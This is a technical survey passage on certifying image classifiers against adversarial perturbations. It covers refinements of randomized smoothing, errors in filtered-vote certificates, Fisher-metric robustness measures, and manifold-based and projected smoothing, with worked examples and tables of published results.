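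To fix this, they measure the base classifier under several noise distributions but still use only one for the vote. Each additional vote share rules out some of the worst-case classifiers, so the certificate can only improve, apart from sampling error, and clean accuracy does not change. One could even divide the space around the input into small cubes and measure the vote share in each. This approximates the best possible certificate as closely as desired, but the number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension. With ten divisions per coordinate, a 32×32 colour image would need 10³⁰⁷² cubes.

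Knowing the boundary's shape can greatly reduce the number of noise distributions needed. If the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at a known point, two noise distributions determine its angle and give the exact certificate. But the shape has to be proven. For an unknown boundary, finding the worst-case region for several kinds of noise is a hard optimisation problem, and Ettedgui and colleagues leave practical implementation to future work. They suggest training base classifiers to have highly curved boundaries, where the additional measurements help most. This is the opposite of the low-curvature training described earlier.

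*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses only one additional distribution. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) report in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* that this second distribution is truncated, and that the method can certify radii that grow as √d but requires more computation.

### How smoothing limits curvature

Smoothing also limits the function curvature of the vote share. The second derivative of p along a direction v of length 1 equals the average of

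(z² − 1)/σ²

over the noisy copies that receive the winning class, counting the others as zero. Here z is the component of the noise along v, divided by σ. The average is largest if exactly the copies with |z| > 1 receive the class, and most negative if exactly the copies with |z| < 1 do. Either way its size is 0.484/σ², so

K = 0.484/σ²

is a global curvature bound for p. It holds for any base classifier, including ReLU networks and transformers, for which the layer-by-layer bounds fail.

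In the disc example, K is 1.94, the margin p − ½ is 0.365, and the margin's gradient at the centre is zero. The closed-form certificate from the section on curvature bounds gives a radius of √(2 × 0.365/1.94) = 0.61, which is already larger than the 0.55 from the vote share alone.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, derive the largest radius that follows from both p and the norm of its gradient. If the base classifier's boundary is a single plane, the gradient of p has the largest norm possible for that vote share. A smaller gradient rules this case out, and the worst case becomes a slab in which the winning class occupies the space between two parallel planes, with other classes on both sides.

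Let a be the probability that a noisy copy falls beyond the plane on the far side from the attack. It follows from the gradient norm g through

φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p)) − φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) = σg,

where φ is the standard normal density. After an attack of length r, the vote share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p) − r/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ),

and the certified radius is the r at which this equals one half. If g has its maximum value, a is zero and the formula reduces to the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

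The improvement is greatest when the gradient is zero, as it is for the disc. The table gives the radius for that case in multiples of σ.

| Vote share | From the share alone | With a gradient of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.865 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 3.29 |

The radius rises from 0.55 to 0.745 for both the disc and the ball in 3,072 dimensions, but the true distance is 0.857 for the disc and 4.67 for the ball. A zero gradient does not prove that the wrong regions surround the input, because two regions on opposite sides can also produce one. The gain is therefore small when the vote share is high. Because the bound is tight, Levine and colleagues regard this small gain as a fundamental negative result about what the gradient can add.

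### Measuring the gradient, and the dipole variant

In practice, the gradient norm has to be estimated by sampling, like the vote share, and Levine and colleagues' estimator needs a number of noisy copies proportional to the input dimension. Even for digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, the certified radii did not grow significantly until the number of copies reached ten million per image. With fewer copies, the certificate could be worse than the standard one, because the permitted failure probability has to cover two estimates instead of one.

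Their alternative, dipole smoothing, evaluates the base classifier at two noisy copies of the input, x + ε and x − ε, for each noise vector ε. It records how often both copies receive the winning class and how often only one does. A single flat boundary cannot produce a pair in which both copies are wrong, because the copies lie on opposite sides of the input. In the disc example, the copies in each pair are always both right or both wrong, so the dipole certificate also gives 0.745.

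The number of pairs needed does not depend on the dimension. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, dipole smoothing gave modest improvements, mainly with a million copies and for images whose radius was already small. For some images with large radii, the radius shrank, typically by less than 1%.

### All the derivatives

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) places these certificates in a general framework. One measures properties of p at the input, such as its value, gradient or Hessian, then finds the lowest vote share that any smoothed classifier with those properties could have at each nearby point. Measuring more properties can enlarge the certified region but never shrink it.

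With Gaussian noise, the Taylor series of p at any point converges to p everywhere. The derivatives of p at the input, taken to all orders, would therefore determine the smoothed classifier and its exact safe region, provided the classifier abstains where no class has more than half the votes. But no practical certificate comes close to this. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* notes that existing methods stop at what it calls second-order information because higher-order information is hard to use.

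Mohapatra and colleagues describe a certificate that uses the first derivative as first-order, while Levine and colleagues call the same certificate second-order. Both groups found that it improves l2 radii only marginally. Mohapatra and colleagues show that it helps more with other kinds of perturbation, because the certified region is no longer a ball. The region extends furthest in the direction of the gradient, where the vote share rises, and least far in the opposite direction. An l2 attacker can choose that worst direction, but an attacker who may alter only the red channel of an image usually cannot. Certified accuracy rose substantially for such attacks and for l1 perturbations.

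They also reduced the number of copies needed. Estimating the whole gradient vector would take about 10 billion copies for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. The certificate requires only certain norms of the gradient, and their estimator for the l2 norm needs a number of copies that grows as √d. They used 200,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image.

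### Using the base classifier's slope

A certificate can also use a bound on how steeply the base classifier's scores can change. In the standard worst case, the score of the winning class drops from 1 to 0 at the plane. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) averages the base classifier's probabilities instead of its votes and assumes that these probabilities have a Lipschitz constant L, so the drop must extend over a distance of at least 1/L. The worst case still has a flat boundary, but the score slopes down across it. For σ = 0.12, L = 4 and an average score of 0.8, this raises the radius from 0.101 to about 0.119. The gain shrinks as the noise or the average score increases.

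Delattre and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant L by searching for steep points, so they describe their reported accuracies as approximations rather than guarantees. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of 0.5, the search gave 19, while the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was almost 10 billion. For LiResNet, a network built to have a small constant, the search gave 4.8 and the product was 6, so using a proven bound would lower the reported accuracies much less.

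Their paper also identifies an error in some earlier work, which divided the permitted failure probability between only two classes and therefore overstated its confidence. A radius that uses the runner-up's share needs confidence bounds that hold for all the classes at once, because sampling also determines which class is the runner-up. Delattre and colleagues instead group the unlikely classes together, which usually leaves three to five bounds to compute, even on ImageNet.

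### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some systems discard noisy copies on which the base classifier has low confidence and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that putting the resulting vote share into the usual formula can give a false certificate. The proof above doesn't cover this share because it compares the probability of one fixed region under two noise distributions, while the share is a ratio whose denominator also changes as the input moves.

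Their simplest example has one input dimension and σ = 1. The system discards all copies between −1 and 1, and assigns class 0 to copies below −1 and class 1 to copies above 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 has 57.6% of the retained votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. In general, the share among retained copies guarantees no positive radius, because for any share below 1, some filter puts the boundary arbitrarily close to the input.

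The repair is to keep the discarded copies in the denominator. In the example, 18.4% of all copies are retained and in class 0, and 13.6% are retained and in class 1. The formula for two classes then gives

½ (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = 0.1,

which is the exact distance. This certifies the same filtered classifier and needs no further runs of the network.

The usual formula remains valid for the retained share if the retained set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. Discarding copies with pixel values outside the permitted range is therefore safe. The formula can fail for sets that are not convex, even connected ones, and Khilji and colleagues give an L-shaped example. A different certificate applies to some of these sets, but it requires a proven limit on the variance of the retained noise at every possible centre.

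The error matters for real image classifiers. Khilji and colleagues tested a published CIFAR-10 classifier that keeps only copies with confidence above 0.9, about half on average. At radius 0.5, the usual formula gave a certified accuracy of 60.1% on the test images, while the repaired certificate gave 32.0%. In a separate search over 128 images, they confirmed 12 cases where the answer changed inside the stated radius.

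Filtering did not improve certification in these tests. The same classifier without the filter certified 39.2% of the images at radius 0.5. A second experiment, on 2,000 images from the related CIFAR-10.2 dataset, used a filter with a proven limit on the variance. At radius 0.2, ordinary smoothing without a filter certified 948 images, the variance-based certificate 892, and the repaired formula 725.

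## Certificates when the data lie on a curved surface

An l2 radius, including the one from Gaussian smoothing, measures changes to an input along a straight line, as if input space were flat. If realistic inputs lie near a curved surface in that space, the straight line between two of them can pass through inputs that never occur, and it can be shorter than any path along the surface. For example, two opposite points on a circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the circle.

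An l2 certificate remains sound when the data lie on a curved surface. A path along the surface is never shorter than the straight line between the same two points, so a certified radius is also a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary along the surface. But the radius may be tiny because of a part of the boundary that no realistic input comes near. Two alternatives are to measure a change in the input by its effect on the network's output, or by its length along the surface near which the data lie.

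### Distance measured by the network's output

The Fisher information metric measures how far apart two nearby probability distributions are. Pulling it back to the inputs means giving each small input step the length of the change it causes in the class probabilities. With pₖ for the probability of class k, the metric at x is the matrix

F(x) = Σ pₖ ∇log pₖ (∇log pₖ)ᵀ, summed over the classes,

and a small step δ has length √(δᵀFδ).

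For a linear network with two inputs and two classes whose scores are x₁ and −x₁, the difference between the class probabilities is tanh(x₁), and F has a single non-zero entry, 1/cosh²(x₁), in the x₁ direction. A step of 0.1 along x₁ has length 0.1 at the decision boundary (x₁ = 0) but only 0.027 at x₁ = 2, where the probabilities barely change. A step along x₂ has length zero because it leaves the output unchanged.

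A geodesic is a shortest path under such a metric, and its length is the geodesic distance. The geodesic distance from x₁ = 2 to the boundary is 1.30, and it stays below π/2 ≈ 1.57 however far away the starting point is. If Λ is a proven upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of F at every input, dividing the geodesic distance by √Λ gives a sound l2 radius. Here Λ = 1, so the radius is 1.30. The Lipschitz radius computed from the scores is exactly 2, so in this case the Fisher metric only reintroduces the flattening caused by the softmax.

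With K classes, F has at most K − 1 directions of non-zero length, so for ten classes of handwritten digits at least 775 of the 784 input directions have length zero. *Canonical foliations of neural networks* (Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel, 2022) studies the surfaces formed by following the zero-length directions, along which the output stays constant, and the paths that cross these surfaces at right angles. An attack should follow the crossing paths. Computing a geodesic exactly requires solving a differential equation, so the paper approximates it with two straight steps. The first follows the direction in which F is largest, and the second corrects for curvature.

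Tron and colleagues tested the two-step attack on a small network trained on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Near the centre of the square, a single straight step can cross into the opposite corner, which has the same label. With the same total budget, the two-step attack changed the label for almost one percentage point more of the test points near the centre, at best, than the single-step attack did, and about half a point more over the whole square. On handwritten digits, the two attacks did about equally well at small budgets, and the two-step attack was clearly better at medium ones. They report that both approximations break down at large budgets.

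This is weak evidence that the metric's curvature matters. Their derivation uses the Riemann curvature tensor, which is zero for the one-dimensional crossing paths of the XOR network. In that experiment they just recompute F after the first step. With two classes, the top eigenvector of F points along the gradient, so the method amounts to two gradient steps instead of one, which usually helps an attack anyway. They compare it only with the one-step version.

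### The Fisher spectral bounds are not certificates

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, proposed the largest eigenvalue of F, averaged over a dataset, as a measure of a network's sensitivity. It rests on the approximation

KL divergence between the outputs at x and x + δ ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where the KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They bound the error by (M/6) d^(3/2) ‖δ‖³, where M is an assumed limit on third derivatives that they never compute. They resize images to 224 × 224 pixels, which makes d^(3/2) about 58 million. On 500 CIFAR-10 images per network the measured error was at most 0.0017, but that is a sample, not a bound. In the linear example, moving from x₁ = 2 to the boundary gives a divergence of 0.60, and the approximation gives 0.14.

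The result is therefore a local approximation, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call the measure a diagnostic tool. They also prove an upper bound on the eigenvalue at each input:

largest eigenvalue of F ≤ 2 max pₖ(1 − pₖ) ‖J‖²,

where J is the Jacobian of the scores. The main text omits the factor of 2, which makes the bound false. At the boundary of the linear example the eigenvalue is 1, and the version without the factor gives 0.5. Their appendix has the correct version. Combined with a proven global limit on ‖J‖, it would supply the Λ needed above, and the certificate would then be another Lipschitz certificate. Their limit for transformers cannot serve this purpose, because it leaves out the query and key weights, which determine how sharply attention responds to a change.

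Another formula in the appendix bounds the randomized smoothing radius by a multiple of the square root of the eigenvalue. For the linear example at x₁ = 2 with σ = 1, this upper bound is 0.17, but the actual radius is 2.

The measure also depends on the network's confidence. Doubling the scores in the example cuts the eigenvalue at x₁ = 2 from 0.071 to 0.0054 without moving the boundary. Rankings based on the measure can also be unreliable. The theoretical bounds placed VGG-16 second from the bottom of four architectures, but on CIFAR-10 it had the lowest measured sensitivity and attack success rates. For one network on medical images, the average fell from 5.95 to 0.0056 when only outputs were available and the measure was estimated from random directions, which almost always miss the direction of the largest eigenvalue.

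### Replacing the surface with a tangent plane

Measuring distance along the surface the data lie on requires a description of that surface, and nobody has one for photographs. The usual substitute is the tangent plane at the input, estimated from nearby examples. Using this plane again assumes zero curvature, this time in the data surface rather than the network.

We can calculate the error on a circle of radius 1. The table compares a step of length s along the circle with a step of the same length along the tangent line.

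| Step length s | Straight-line distance covered on the circle | Gap between the end of the tangent step and the circle | Gap as a share of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.118 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.959 | 0.414 | 41% |
| 2 | 1.683 | 1.236 | 62% |

If the data lie on a circle of radius R, a small step of length s along the tangent ends about s²/(2R) away from the circle. Curvature distorts distances less than positions. When R = 1 and s = 1, the straight-line distance between two points is only 4% shorter than the distance along the circle, but the tangent step ends 0.41 away from the circle. To keep this gap below 5% of the step length, the step must be no longer than a tenth of the radius of curvature.

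The gap matters for a certificate because the tangent line touches the circle at a single point, so a proof that covers only the line does not cover any other point on the circle. To extend the proof to all points within s along the circle, the margin on the line must exceed L·s²/(2R), where L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin. The certificate then needs proven values for L and for the data's curvature.

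### Randomized Manifold Smoothing

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, shape the smoothing noise to fit the data around each input. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the input's 500 nearest neighbours in the dataset.
2. Calculate the directions in which the neighbours vary, and the variance λⱼ along each.
3. Add Gaussian noise only along these directions, with standard deviation σ√λⱼ.
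4. Take a vote over the noisy copies and calculate the usual radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certificate uses the proof in *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) that Gaussian noise with unequal variances certifies an ellipsoid. Rescaling the coordinates makes the noise equal in all directions, the ordinary proof then gives a ball, and undoing the rescaling stretches the ball into an ellipsoid. Here, the ellipsoid's half-axes have length r√λⱼ.

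The main test was detecting smiles in 100 face photographs from the CelebA dataset. At σ = 1, the method certified 86% of the images, while ordinary smoothing certified 45%, all of them by answering "no smile". But at the same σ, the ordinary noise was larger, with a typical length of 388 compared with 60 for the shaped noise. Niazi and colleagues therefore added two comparisons with noise of matching length. The table gives certified accuracy.

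| σ | Ordinary | Matched length, all directions | Matched length, neighbours' directions only | Manifold smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |
| 2 | 45% | 45% | 69% | 72% |

Most of the remaining gain comes from limiting the noise to about 500 of the 150,528 input dimensions. Scaling the noise by the variances adds 2 to 4 images out of 100 at the larger noise levels. Results on face segmentation and ImageNet are consistent with this (at σ = 0.5, 84% of face pixels are certified, against 27%), but these comparisons use equal σ, not equal noise length.

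The certified region is also much smaller than the variation between real faces. In the rescaled coordinates, each of the 500 neighbours lies at a distance of about 22 from their mean. At σ = 1, the average certified radius was 1.16, about a twentieth of that distance. With only 100 noisy copies per image, no radius could exceed 1.5σ.

Niazi and colleagues prove that the estimated ellipsoid approaches the ideal one on the tangent plane. Its relative error is of the order of

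√(m/k) + ρ/τ,

where m is the dimension of the surface, k the number of neighbours, ρ the distance to the farthest of them and τ the surface's reach. (The reach is the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface. For a circle it is the radius.) More neighbours reduce the first term but increase the second. The theorem assumes that the method keeps exactly m directions, with m well below k. The main experiments kept every direction that 500 neighbours can supply, and nobody has measured τ for face photographs, so the theorem gives no error for the ellipsoids actually reported.

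Certifying one image took 21 to 236 seconds with 500 neighbours and the software used for the main results. The noisy copies accounted for 4 to 8 seconds of this, while the neighbour search took about 5 seconds in some runs and more than 210 in others. The search compares images by straight-line distance, which Niazi and colleagues consider more reasonable for aligned faces than for ordinary photographs, where an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

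### Projected smoothing

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, use one plane for the whole dataset. They compute the p directions in which the training images vary most and place them in the columns of a matrix U. The classifier reduces each input x to the p numbers Uᵀx, adds noise to those, reconstructs an image from each noisy copy and takes a vote. If the vote certifies a radius R, the answer stays the same for every perturbation δ with

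‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

This region is a cylinder, limited to R within the plane and unlimited in every direction perpendicular to it. It is sound whether or not the data are flat. A plane can contain a curved surface if it has enough dimensions, as a two-dimensional plane contains a circle.

| Dataset | Method | Directions kept | Accuracy | Median certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary smoothing | all 3,072 | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ |
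| CIFAR-10 | Projected smoothing | 450 | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Ordinary smoothing | all 3,072 | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Projected smoothing | 150 | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |

The volumes are fractions of the cube of all possible images, and those for projected smoothing are lower bounds. Comparing volumes exaggerates the difference between projected and ordinary smoothing, because a ball in 3,072 dimensions with 10¹²⁰² times the volume has only 2.5 times the radius. The radii within the plane were similar for both methods, so an l2 attacker who stays in the plane needs about as small a change against projected smoothing as against ordinary smoothing.

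Ordinary networks are sensitive to changes in the perpendicular directions. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected classifier using only directions in which the images hardly vary. To succeed about as often as an unrestricted attack, they had to let each pixel change by roughly four times as much, but people could still easily recognise the altered images.

Projection adds little computation to the vote itself. Bounding the volume took another 16 to 19 seconds per image and needed too much memory for ImageNet, but checking whether the certificate covers a particular perturbation takes only one matrix multiplication.

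### Perturbations that leave the surface

A small example shows how the guarantees differ. Suppose the data lie on the x₁ axis, the input is (0, 0) and the base classifier is wrong wherever x₂ exceeds 0.01. Ordinary smoothing certifies a radius of 0.01. Manifold smoothing adds noise only along x₁, so the classifier labels every noisy copy correctly whatever the value of σ, but a change of just over 0.01 in x₂ makes it mislabel every copy. Projected smoothing discards x₂, so changing x₂ cannot affect the answer.

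| Method | Changes within the plane | Changes perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | Certified up to R | Certified up to R |
| Manifold smoothing | Certified inside the ellipsoid, with the noise fixed at x | Nothing proved |
| Projected smoothing | Certified up to R | Certified at any size |

The region certified by manifold smoothing excludes almost all real images. It is an ellipsoid within a slice through x, parallel to the neighbours' directions of variation. The slice contains a neighbour only if x is an exact weighted combination of the 500 neighbours, with weights that add up to 1, which is practically never true of a new photograph.

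The certificate also requires the noise to stay fixed at x. If someone submits an altered image z, the deployed system looks up the neighbours of z and uses different noise, so it is no longer the classifier that the certificate describes. Applying the certified classifier would require knowing the original x. Eiras and colleagues, who also choose the noise separately for each input, keep a memory of earlier inputs so that their certificates remain consistent, but Pfrommer and colleagues point out that this makes the answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive.

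Projected smoothing avoids this problem because U is the same for every input. Khilji and colleagues give the general condition that, if a learned map places the centre of the noise, a certificate for the original input also needs a proven limit on how far that centre can move when the input changes. For a projection onto a plane, the centre never moves further than the input does. A neural network that maps images onto a curved surface would need a proven Lipschitz constant.
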